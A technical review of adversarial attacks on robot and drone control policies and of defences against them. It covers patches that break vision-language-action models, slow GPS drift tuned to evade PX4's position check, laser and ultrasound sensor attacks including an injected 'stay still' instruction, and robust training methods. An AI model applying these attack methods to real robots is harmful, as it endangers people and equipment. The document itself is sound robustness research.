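Random patterns did little harm to most policies. LSTM-GMM was an exception on the Lift task, where a random pattern reduced its success rate from 0.95 to 0.41. Vanilla behavior cloning, which had nearly the same success rate without an attack, was unaffected. The two methods differ in more than memory, so this does not prove that memory made LSTM-GMM fragile.

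### Patches against vision-language-action models

VLA models are also imitation-learned, but they have much larger networks and far more varied training data. OpenVLA, a public model with about 7 billion parameters, takes one camera image and an instruction and outputs actions as discrete codes. OpenVLA-OFT improves the fine-tuning, adds a second camera on the wrist and outputs continuous actions. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, also uses both cameras and generates short sequences of actions with a method related to diffusion.

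Researchers often attack these models with a patch, a small square that covers part of the image. The patch's pixels can be any color instead of staying within a small ε of the original, but the rest of the image is unchanged. An attacker can print the patch and place it in the robot's view, which requires no access to the software.

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces EDPA, an attack that needs only the parameters of the model's encoders. The image encoder converts each small region of the image into a list of numbers. EDPA searches for a patch, covering 5% of the image, that moves these lists far from their normal values and changes how closely they match the words of the instruction.

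*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) presents VASA, an attack on a later stage. When a VLA model calculates an action, it gives each image region an attention weight, which controls how much that region contributes. The weights add up to 1, so a patch that attracts more weight leaves less for the gripper and the target object. VASA searches for patches with this effect.

Both teams used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The table shows average success rates from Yin and Zhang, with the retained share in brackets.

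| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch | VASA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.8% | 50.5% (0.66) | 0.0% (0.00) | 0.0% (0.00) |
| π0 | 85.5% | 80.8% (0.95) | 53.9% (0.63) | 37.4% (0.44) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 80.3% (0.83) | 35.2% (0.36) | 2.3% (0.02) |

OpenVLA-OFT was more capable than OpenVLA, with a failure rate of 3.2% compared with 23.2%. A random patch raised these rates to 19.7% and 49.5%, which widened OpenVLA-OFT's lead from 20 points to 30. About two thirds of its lead under the random patch therefore existed without any patch. OpenVLA-OFT led by 35 points under EDPA, but VASA reduced that lead to 2 points.

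π0 was less capable than OpenVLA-OFT but withstood both computed attacks better. The contrast is clearest on LIBERO's longest tasks. Without a patch, π0 failed 42.0% of them and OpenVLA-OFT only 4.8%, but with an EDPA patch, π0 failed 70.7% and OpenVLA-OFT 86.4%.

The EDPA results for these two models are identical in both papers, including the error margins, so they count as one measurement. Yin and Zhang describe the VASA results as evidence that the attack transfers between models, but do not make clear whether they computed new patches for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. If they reused OpenVLA's patches, ones built for each model could do more damage.

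Differences other than capability may explain the results. OpenVLA has one camera, so a single patch corrupts its only view. The other models have two views, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each but could not make the two look like one physical patch seen from both angles. They suggest that OpenVLA's image encoder depends too heavily on the appearance of the robot arm, which is visible in nearly all its training images. The patches they computed also resemble a robot arm. OpenVLA-OFT inherited this encoder and added wrist images only during fine-tuning, while π0's original training included them. If this explanation is right, training on varied camera views protected π0 more than its skill at the task did.

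A patch can cause these failures without hiding the information the task requires. Yin and Zhang restored most of OpenVLA's lost success by fine-tuning its image encoder on patched images, so the rest of the image must have contained enough information to complete the tasks.

### How little the attacker needs

Yin and Zhang found that a VASA patch covering 2% of the image caused 70–80% of runs to fail, and one covering 5% caused every run to fail.

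An attacker can disrupt a robot policy without knowing how the whole task will unfold. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a patch for OpenVLA that is computed from only the first few frames of a run and then left unchanged. Runs can last 220 to 520 steps. Across the four LIBERO suites, the attack success rate was 72% to 90% with 40 frames and 33% to 83% with 10. The attacker still needed internal information from the model, including its attention weights.

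Patches also work outside simulation. Yin and Zhang ran 100 trials of each of five tasks on a real robot arm, and a printed VASA patch reduced the average success rate from 71.6% to 23.0%. Success at stacking cubes, which requires precision, fell most, from 66% to 14%. The trials did not include a random printed patch, so part of the drop could come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

### OpenVLA and π0 under the same attacks

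*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares OpenVLA with π0 on a wider range of attacks. It uses eight on OpenVLA and four on π0. The other four exploit OpenVLA's discrete action codes, so they don't apply to π0, which outputs continuous actions. Counting successful attacks would therefore exaggerate the difference between the models. The table shows average success rates for the shared attacks.

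| Attack | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 92% |
| EDPA | 0% | 82% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 76% |
| Picture of a second robot arm | 4% | 45% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 21% |

UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack, like EDPA, are patches that disturb the image encoder. UPA-RFAS tends to create robot-like features at the patch's location, while VLA-Hijack suppresses the features of the real robot.

π0, the more capable model here, was also more robust to all four attacks. The gap under EDPA and UPA-RFAS may partly reflect how the researchers made the patches. Wang, Xu and Li computed different patches for the two models, but only on the Spatial suite, and then reused them on the other three. They note that the EDPA and UPA-RFAS patches transferred poorly on π0.

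The results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. Under their EDPA patches, π0 succeeded about 70% of the time on the Spatial suite, close to the 72% that Wang, Xu and Li found. On the Object suite, it succeeded only about 60% of the time, compared with 95% under the reused patch. The two studies probably used different versions or settings of π0, because its success rate on the longest tasks without an attack was 59% in one and 85% in the other.

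The picture of a second robot arm is the attack most like sensor spoofing, and it did more damage to π0 than EDPA or UPA-RFAS did. The real arm's joint sensors still reported its true position, so comparing their readings with the camera image could have exposed the false arm. Wang, Xu and Li base their defense on this comparison, but ordinary imitation training does not encourage a model to make it.

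### Explicit reasoning

Some VLA models reason before they act, which could in principle filter out errors in the image. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* with three models on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning step. DeepThinkVLA first writes a plan in words (a chain of thought). RD-VLA instead refines an internal list of numbers by running the same network layers 12 times.

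Each combination of model and disturbance was run for 600 episodes. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the computed attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.03.

| Model | Parameters | No disturbance | Random noise | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96.5% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 18.2% |
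| DeepThinkVLA | 3 billion | 93.0% | 92.7% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 0.5 billion | 89.2% | 14.8% | 65.2% | 0.0% |

The single-step result for RD-VLA comes from an attack computed on DeepThinkVLA, so it probably understates RD-VLA's vulnerability. The single-step result for OpenVLA-OFT was also misleading, because the model looked robust to one gradient step but not to ten.

The model with a written plan did best under the strongest attack, and the model with internal reasoning did worst. But the models also differ in size, network structure and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. When Trinh and colleagues switched off DeepThinkVLA's plan under random noise, its success rate changed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The plan therefore doesn't seem to explain the model's resistance to noise, though the test didn't include the computed attacks.

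A more direct test of capability came from varying how many times RD-VLA repeated its reasoning layers, because this left the network's parameters unchanged.

| Repetitions | Success without attack | Success under attack | Change in action per unit change in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 49.0 |

More repetitions made the model more capable but barely changed its sensitivity to the attack. The success rates under attack could not fall below zero, which could have hidden a difference, but the last column has no such limit and shows no meaningful difference either. RD-VLA was trained with 12 repetitions, so it may have scored low with 4 partly because that setting was unfamiliar.

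A written plan might still help an operator notice an attack, for example if it names the wrong object, but plans revealed little about altered images in a test of DeepThinkVLA. Trinh and colleagues scored how well the model's plans agreed with its instructions. For altered images, this separated attacked episodes from normal ones only slightly better than chance at best (0.46 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The plan and the action both depend on the same false image, so they tend to shift together and remain consistent.

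### Undirected errors and directed attacks

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 8 points, while an adversarially computed change of at most 0.03 per pixel lowered it by 78. As in the earlier steering example, random errors mostly cancel, while computed ones add up. The cloning loss does not penalize a model for being sensitive to computed errors.

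More capable policies were often more resistant to undirected errors. OpenVLA-OFT tolerated a random patch better than OpenVLA did, and Diffusion Policy, the most capable behavior cloning method, showed no measurable loss under random patterns. But the relationship is inconsistent. RD-VLA's success rate without an attack was only 7 points below OpenVLA-OFT's, yet it fell by 74 points under noise.

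Capability predicted robustness to computed attacks poorly. In both Yin and Zhang's patch comparison and Trinh and colleagues' reasoning comparison, the least capable of the three models did worst, but the most capable did not do best. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Of these comparisons, only the test of RD-VLA's repetitions changed capability alone, and the change made no difference to robustness.

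The strongest evidence that capability improves robustness is Diffusion Policy's resistance to attack patterns computed on other methods, but that resistance depended on the attacker not having a similar policy. For VLA models, a similar policy is often easy to obtain because developers commonly fine-tune a public model for their own robot. Wang, Xu and Li point out that an attacker can compute a patch on the same public model, and that the patch is likely to work on the fine-tuned version even if that version's parameters and training data are private. A developer who chooses the most capable public model may therefore gain resistance to ordinary disturbances while giving attackers a close substitute on which to develop attacks.

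## Learned controllers under GPS and other physical sensor spoofing

The attacks in the last two sections mostly relied on errors calculated from the parameters of the target network or a similar one. A GPS spoofer can succeed without this calculation by sending a plausible false position for long enough. Three recent studies tested learned drone controllers against false positions in simulation, and a fourth attacked the cameras and microphone of a real robot arm.

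### Slow drift and per-step perturbation

Most benchmarks limit how far the observation may be from the truth at any moment, |x′ₜ − xₜ| ≤ ε, and let the attacker choose a new error at every step. A spoofer who wants to avoid detection has a different limit. The offset bₜ can grow large, but it has to change slowly:

|bₜ − bₜ₋₁| ≤ r

After t readings the offset can therefore reach r × t.

To illustrate the difference, the table shows how four false signals affect a simplified PX4 filter over 30 seconds. We assume the filter predicts the drone's motion perfectly, uses a gain of K = 0.1, receives ten satellite readings a second, and ignores any reading more than 5 meters from its prediction.

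| False signal | Gap between reading and prediction | Error in estimated position after 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of +1 or −1 m in each reading | about 1 m | about 0.2 m |
| Constant offset of 1 m | 1 m, then shrinking | 1 m |
| Sudden offset of 30 m | 30 m, so the filter ignores it | 0 m |
| Drift of 0.1 m per reading | rises to 1 m and stays there | 29 m |

Under drift, the gap settles at r/K, or 1 meter, because at that point each correction moves the estimate as far as the false position has moved. The gap stays at 1 meter however far the false position drifts.

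A benchmark with ε = 1 meter would include the constant offset but nothing like the 29-meter error.

False images and false positions also affect the control loop differently. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, describes how a false image changes the robot's action, which changes its viewpoint and therefore its next image, so errors can grow. When a spoofed position drifts, the controller keeps steering to cancel the reported error. The reported track stays straight while the true track bends in the direction opposite to the drift, so an operator who watches only the reported position has no reason to intervene.

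### A false position alongside an accurate camera

Jung and colleagues tested GPS spoofing on the kind of drone policy described in the first section, which combines a depth image with the distance and direction to the goal. They trained it with TD3 in AirSim, a flight simulator with realistic images. The policy chose a speed and a change of heading every 0.1 seconds.

Their first attacker could report any position. At each step, the attacker tested false positions on the policy, together with the depth image the drone would currently receive, and sent one that made the policy steer the drone toward an obstacle. In the flight they show, the drone left its route and crashed. This attack requires the policy's parameters, a good estimate of what the camera shows, and a drone that doesn't check its position readings.

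Jung and colleagues' second attacker knew only the drone's true position, for example from radar, and had to get past PX4's check on satellite readings. To find out how fast the false position could move, they ran PX4 in a separate simulator and shifted the reported latitude and longitude by about 0.00003 degrees, or 3 meters, every 30 readings. (The paper also gives this step as 0.0003 degrees, but only the smaller value fits its other figures.) After 35 seconds, PX4's estimated position was about 39 meters from the true one, and the gap between the satellite readings and PX4's predictions had never reached the rejection threshold.

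They then applied this rate, 0.1 meters every 0.1 seconds, to the policy in AirSim. The obstacle stood 100 meters ahead and the goal was about 150 meters away, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 meters to one side. The attacker moved the false position in a constant direction, chosen to make the goal appear to shift toward the obstacle. The drone hit the obstacle in both layouts, but avoided it when there was no spoofing.

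The depth image was accurate throughout and showed the obstacle, so the policy had the information it needed to avoid the collisions. The failure came from how the network weighed its inputs, not from limits on what any policy can infer. Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons, though they did not test either by changing the network. One network handles both obstacle avoidance and progress toward the goal, so a change in the goal's direction can alter the action even close to an obstacle. The goal's distance and direction also enter the network at a late layer, which may give them a large influence.

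Jung and colleagues report only a handful of example flights and no success rates, so their results show that a slow drift can cause a collision but not how often it does. They tested only one policy, and a better one might have avoided the obstacle. PX4 and the learned policy never ran together because they were difficult to connect. In a combined system, the drone's own maneuvers could affect PX4's check, and the achievable drift might be faster or slower.

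### Policies hardened against a different attack

Panda and colleagues compared six drone policies under GPS spoofing. The simulated drone had to cross airspace with moving obstacles, which broadcast their own positions and velocities. It had no camera. Its observation consisted of

goal − own position, obstacle − own position, and obstacle velocity

so an error in its own position shifted the goal and the obstacles by the same amount, and no other sensor could contradict it.

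In the first test, the reported position had a constant offset for the whole flight. The drone had 500 steps to reach its goal. Panda and colleagues ran 100 test flights and repeated the comparison at several traffic densities.

| Policy | Disturbance during training | Success under a fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | Higher than PR-MDP, far below CurAd |
| PR-MDP | An adversary sometimes takes over the action | About 20–24% |
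| NR-MDP | An adversary mixes its own command into every action | Almost none |
| AutoLiRPA | False observations within a budget, using the smoothness regularization of Zhang and colleagues | Almost none |
| Adversarial meta-learning | False observations at five strengths | Almost none |
| CurAd | An adversary in the actions, then false observations of increasing strength | 99–100% |

Ordinary DDPG, with no training against attacks, outperformed the robust baselines. Panda and colleagues conclude that robustness to the disturbance used in training does not necessarily carry over to a differently structured attack. This makes sense for PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which learned to cope with wrong actions while their observations stayed accurate. AutoLiRPA and the meta-learned policy did train on false observations, but with computed errors rather than a constant offset.

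A simpler explanation may also be that these policies rarely arrive even without spoofing. Panda and colleagues do not report how often the policies succeed without it, so nobody can calculate what share of that success remains under spoofing. Training for robustness can make a policy cautious, and a cautious drone can run out of steps whether or not its position is false. In the paper's training runs, rewards fell as the adversary's influence on the actions increased. The AutoLiRPA policy had at most 100 training episodes against a large budget, which may not have been enough to learn the task. The finding is therefore good evidence that robust training does not guarantee resistance to GPS spoofing, but weaker evidence that it made these policies more vulnerable.

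*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* reports a similar lack of transfer in VLA models. It covers 17 disturbances to observations, actions, instructions and surroundings. Models hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds.

CurAd (curriculum adaptation) is the exception. It starts from a policy trained against an adversary that perturbed its actions, then attacks the policy's observations with a budget that rises from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. At each stage, training adjusts the critic, the network that estimates the return, using its temporal-difference (TD) errors, which are much the same quantity that Rani and Franceschetti's detector averages. To keep the critic's estimates stable as the attack becomes stronger, CurAd sorts a sample of these errors from the current stage and another from the previous stage, then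 trains the critic to reduce the average difference between the sorted lists. The adaptation took 2.35 hours on one graphics card and adds no computation during flight.

Panda and colleagues also offer a mathematical bound on the loss of return under a new attack, which applies if the TD errors under that attack are distributed much like those at the end of training. The proof has a gap because it assumes that similar sets of TD errors must come from similar situations. Smoothness guarantees only the reverse, that similar situations produce similar errors. Very different situations can also produce similar errors, for instance if the critic is equally accurate in both. The support for CurAd therefore comes from the experiments.

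Those experiments also have weaknesses. Panda and colleagues compared policies from three stages of the curriculum and kept the one from a budget of 4, apparently because it handled traffic most reliably under a fixed GPS offset. This spoofing was not used in training, but it may have influenced the choice of policy, although the three performed similarly. The researchers also did not test independently trained copies of each policy, leaving that to future work. Corsi and colleagues found that the share of unsafe inputs varied more than threefold among such copies of their navigation agents, which differed only in their random starting parameters.

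### An offset that depends on the obstacles

In a second test, whenever the drone came near an obstacle, the attacker shifted the drone's reported position directly away from the obstacle, so the gap looked wider than it was. The offset could reach 8 meters, and limits on its speed and acceleration kept it smooth enough to resemble real motion.

Most policies still reached the goal, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the attack's effect. CurAd earned the highest rewards, and its median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline's. NR-MDP had the lowest rewards and the longest flights. DDPG was in the middle with the remaining policies, so its advantage under a fixed offset did not clearly extend to this attack.

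Panda and colleagues also compared the smallest gap to an obstacle according to the false position with the smallest true gap. The difference was smallest for CurAd, which they interpret as a more accurate internal picture of risk. The geometry suggests another reading. When the offset points directly away from the obstacle,

apparent gap = true gap + offset

so the difference is roughly the attacker's offset at the closest point. The attacker applies a larger offset the closer the drone comes. A policy that keeps its distance, or passes quickly, would therefore get a small difference even if it relied fully on every false reading. That would be a real advantage, but it would come from the route and not from recognizing false positions.

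### Aircraft that share corrupted positions

Small delivery drones may have to keep apart by broadcasting their GPS positions to each other. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when all these positions become unreliable. They simulated drones modeled on Amazon's MK30 in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. The drones flew two routes of about 10 kilometers that crossed and later merged. Once a second, each drone could speed up or slow down by 2.57 meters per second, or keep its speed. All of them used the same policy, which received the drone's own state and those of up to five others within 500 meters.

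At each step, an adversary had probability R of replacing this observation with a false one. Positions could be wrong by up to 60 meters in each coordinate, speeds by 2 meters per second, and headings by 5 degrees. The adversary used a form of the fast gradient sign method to make the situation look as bad as possible within these limits.

Zongo and colleagues trained a nominal policy with PPO on accurate observations. They then trained a robust policy on corrupted ones, with two penalties. An invariance penalty discouraged it from choosing different actions for the true and false observations, and an anchoring penalty kept its actions on accurate observations close to those of the nominal policy. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 meters of each other, and averaged over 100 episodes.

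With accurate observations, the two policies were about equally safe. Although it was not trained against position errors, the nominal policy had almost no near-collisions with errors of up to 60 meters in up to about a quarter of its observations (R ≈ 0.25). The robust policy had almost none up to R ≈ 0.35. At R = 0.95, the nominal policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy about 5. This is direct evidence that performance on accurate observations does not determine robustness.

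Part of that tolerance comes from the adversary's chance of striking being independent at each step. At R = 0.35, an average run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds. A single mistaken speed change puts a drone about 4 meters out of place in that time, and the policy can correct it at the next accurate observation. The chance of ten false observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000, whereas a real spoofer would normally falsify all ten.

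In a drag-off attack, the spoofer first matches the genuine signal and then slowly moves the reported position away from the truth. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of corruption does not cover an adversary who keeps pushing in one direction for many steps, and they expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. The corruption they tested would also be easier to detect than a drag-off attack. A position that jumps 60 meters in one second implies a speed well above the drones' maximum of 36 meters per second, so a simple motion check could reject it.

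The adversary may also be weak because it looks for a false observation with a low estimated value. The critic attack that made the Walker2d agent seem far more robust than it was did the same. In training, the adversary always used the nominal policy's value network. If it did so in the tests too, only the nominal policy was attacked using its own value network. Both thresholds, 0.25 and 0.35, could be lower against a better attack.

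Removing the penalties one at a time showed that both mattered. Near-collisions were frequent with the invariance penalty alone, even without corruption. With anchoring alone, the policy behaved well at low rates but deteriorated sharply above R ≈ 0.5. Zongo and colleagues did not compare their method with any other robust training method, so the results show that training on corrupted observations helps, but not that their version is best.

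### Lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, attacked the sensors of a real robot arm as well as a simulated one. Their attackers knew nothing about the VLA model that controlled the arm. They used six attacks on its cameras and two on its microphone:

- Laser blinding overexposes the image.
- Light projection adds a false picture to the scene or the lens.
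- A rapidly switched laser draws colored stripes, because the camera records an image row by row.
- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection can discolor stripes of the image.
- The same interference can cut out part of the image and join the rest together wrongly.
- Ultrasound shakes the camera's motion sensor, so the image stabilizer blurs a steady image.
- Inaudible ultrasound drowns out the spoken instruction.
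- A laser or ultrasound adds a false instruction, here one telling the robot to ignore its task and stay still.

Several of these attacks disrupt a sensor rather than spoof it. Light projection and the false instruction come closest to spoofing, because they add content that could be real.

Lu and colleagues simulated each attack's effect on the inputs in LIBERO, using formulas given in an appendix to *Phantom Menace*. Laser blinding, for example, blends the camera image with a recorded laser pattern, and at the strongest setting the pattern has a weight of 0.9 and the real image 0.1. Each cell in the table starts with the success rate in simulation, averaged over LIBERO's four suites with camera attacks at full strength. The second number is the number of successes in ten runs on a real arm that had to pick up and place a block. π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs actions as discrete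 codes.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
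| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False instruction added | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

Physical and simulated results differ widely for the camera attacks, although Lu and colleagues describe the two as strongly aligned. π0-fast succeeded about 75% of the time in simulation, averaged over the six attacks, and in none of 60 runs on the real arm, a difference too large to be chance. The models had only an hour of demonstrations on the real arm, which may have left them less robust there, or the physical signals may have been stronger than the simulated ones. The simulation greatly underestimated the danger, and the drone studies with no physical test may do the same.

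On the real arm, π0 and π0-fast both succeeded in all ten runs without an attack, but under the camera attacks π0 succeeded in 11 of 60 runs and π0-fast in none. Ten runs are too few to establish that the two models were equally capable, but the difference under attack could not have been predicted from their scores without one.

OpenVLA-OFT had the highest success rate in simulation without an attack and the lowest when the attacker added a false instruction. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a component that strengthens the instruction's influence on how the model processes images. The component makes the model better at following instructions, and therefore more likely to follow the attacker's.

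When the attack removed the entire instruction, success depended on whether the scene revealed the task. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98% of runs on the Object suite, where each scene goes with one task. It succeeded in only 10% on the Goal suite, where the same scene can go with several tasks, so no model could do well without the instruction.

As a defense, Lu and colleagues retrained the models on data in which 30% of the examples contained one of the six camera attacks. At medium strength, OpenVLA's average success under ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 44%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68% to 97%. OpenVLA improved much less under light projection, from 42% to 45%. Without an attack, retraining lowered success by only 3 points for OpenVLA and 2 for π0, and changed it by less than 1 point for the other two models. But the tests used the same six attacks as the training and ran only in simulation,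 so they do not show whether the retrained models would withstand an unfamiliar attack, or even a familiar one on the real arm.

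## Training a policy to withstand false observations

The most direct way to prepare a policy for false observations is to include some in its training. An attacker alters the observations while the agent trains, but the agent's reward still depends on the true state. The agent should then learn actions that work even when a reading is wrong. This method often fails, and most later methods change either the attacker or the penalty in the training objective.

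### Attacked observations in the training data

Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO in 2020, using the critic attack described earlier to alter observations at either half or all of the training steps. With half the steps altered, returns without an attack during testing fell from 3,168 to 174 on Hopper, from 5,271 to 234 on Humanoid, and from 4,620 to −11 on Walker2d. Altering every step lowered all three further. Under the strongest attack, the Hopper agent trained with half the steps altered had a return of 42, compared with 734 for an agent that had no such training.

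The Atari agents kept more of their skill but gained no protection. Training with half the frames altered by the attacker lowered the DQN agent's attack-free score in BankHeist only from 1,308 to 1,126. Under attack, the agent trained this way scored 9, compared with 56 for the undefended agent.

An attack that is too strong can prevent learning. An agent that falls over at every attempt receives almost no reward, whichever action it tries, so it can't find out which actions are better. An attack can also be too weak. Against undefended agents, the critic attack was much weaker than the strongest attack, so an agent trained against it may learn to withstand it but not a stronger one.

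Ordinary performance did not always collapse. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained Hopper agents against the same type of attacker, and the agents achieved a return of 2,755 without an attack. But the strongest attack reduced this to 291, less than half the undefended agent's return under attack. The training therefore failed to protect agents more consistently than it reduced their ordinary performance.

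### Penalizing changes of action

Smoothness regularization trains the policy on accurate observations and adds a penalty to the objective. For each state the agent visits, training searches for the permitted false observation that would change the action most, and penalizes the size of that change.

Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty from their bound on the loss of return, which is proportional to the largest total variation distance between the action distributions for true and false observations. This distance is difficult to compute for most distributions, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence limits it:

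total variation distance ≤ √(½ × KL)

For continuous commands, PPO draws each action from a normal distribution. The network outputs its mean μ(s), and the standard deviation σ is the same in every state. For a single command, the divergence between the distributions for the true state s and the false state ŝ is

KL = ln(σ/σ) + [σ² + (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²]/(2σ²) − ½

The logarithm is zero and the σ² term cancels the ½, which leaves

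KL = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²)

Suppose σ is 0.2 meters per second and a false observation shifts the commanded speed by 0.1 meters per second. The divergence is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125, so the total variation distance is at most 0.25. The exact value is about 0.20. If the policy outputs several commands, their divergences add.

The penalty is the sum of the worst divergences over the states visited in training:

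R = Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²)

Training then minimizes the ordinary PPO loss plus λR, where the weight λ sets how much smoothness matters compared with return.

The bound depends on the policy's sensitivity in the worst state, but the penalty sums sensitivity over many states because a sum is easier to minimize. The sum can be small even if the policy is very sensitive in one state, and it omits states that the agent would reach only under attack. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but it does not guarantee that the trained policy is robust.

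Finding the worst ŝ is also difficult. The penalty and its gradient are both zero when ŝ equals s, so a gradient search that starts at the true state never moves. One remedy is to add random noise to each step of the search. The other, convex relaxation, calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all of B(s) at once, much as the verification software in the grid task did. These bounds give a value at least as large as the true maximum, so lowering that value also limits the true maximum.

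The table shows returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| PPO training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 → 734 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| Half the steps attacked | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
| Smoothness penalty, noisy search | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| Smoothness penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

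With the noisy search, Humanoid's retained share rose from 0.17 to 0.92, and Hopper's from 0.23 to 0.40. Humanoid's return without an attack also rose by 26%, so robustness does not have to reduce performance. Humanoid is known to be hard to train, and ordinary training probably left it well short of its best return. The penalty on erratic responses may have made learning easier. Returns can vary greatly between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times for each robot. Most of the agents trained with the penalty remained more robust than the ordinary ones.

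The penalty can also reduce performance when there is no attack. In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the return of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, from 7,117 to 3,632. This slower robot still earned 3,028 under the strongest attack, whereas the one trained without the penalty ended up running backwards. The attack budget was twice Hopper's, so the penalty forced the policy to respond similarly to a wider range of readings. On Hopper, increasing λ did not improve robustness indefinitely either, and at the largest weight the return without an attack was only 1,436.

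### Certified actions

DQN agents choose from a fixed list of actions, so their penalty works differently. It applies when a permitted false observation could bring another action's estimated value above, or close to, that of the original best action. The penalty stops decreasing once the original action leads by a set margin.

Convex relaxation can then prove that some actions are safe from attack. If the lowest possible value of the chosen action exceeds the highest possible value of every other action, no observation within the budget can change the choice. The certified action rate is the share of actions in a test for which this proof succeeds.

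Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, against changes of up to one brightness step per pixel. The attacks they tried did not noticeably reduce the score in any of the four games. In BankHeist, the agent scored 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 with one. An uncertified action is therefore not necessarily vulnerable. One Pong agent, trained with a gradient search instead of convex relaxation, kept its perfect score under attack although none of its actions were certified.

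A high certification rate is also weaker evidence than it seems unless it reaches 100%. If an attacker changes one uncertified action in BankHeist, the game may move into situations that the test never covered, where fewer actions are certified. For continuous commands, the calculation limits how far an attacker can shift an action, but in most tasks it cannot limit how much that shift reduces the return.

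### Training against a learned adversary

A policy can respond very smoothly to its observations and still choose a dangerous route. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer but wide. The short bridge is better when vision is clear, but the wide one is better in fog because a small steering error on the narrow bridge is fatal.

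Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that false observations can mislead an agent even in a grid world with no neural network. The agent followed the shortest path to its goal, which passed several traps. The adversary could only report a neighboring cell in place of the agent's true one, but this was enough to make the agent step into a trap repeatedly. A policy that used the history of observations almost eliminated the adversary's effect.

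Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains a second network to attack the agent. The adversary receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the software clips to the budget. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent's parameters stay fixed while the adversary practices lowering its return.
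2. The adversary's parameters stay fixed while the agent practices earning return despite the false observations.

Unlike the attacker in simple adversarial training, the learned adversary learns from the long-term consequences of its attacks. It doesn't need the agent's gradients, but it must be able to run the agent many times. It damaged ordinary agents more than any of the five earlier attacks did. On HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa reduced the agent's return to 489, while the learned adversary reduced it to −660.

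Against a fixed adversary, a single observation no longer determines the true state, so earlier observations and actions provide extra information. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave some agents a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that keeps a summary of the past. For each combination of robot and method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table shows returns without an attack and under the most damaging of the attacks they tried, which included hundreds of adversaries.

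| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,696 → −513 | 5,609 → −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
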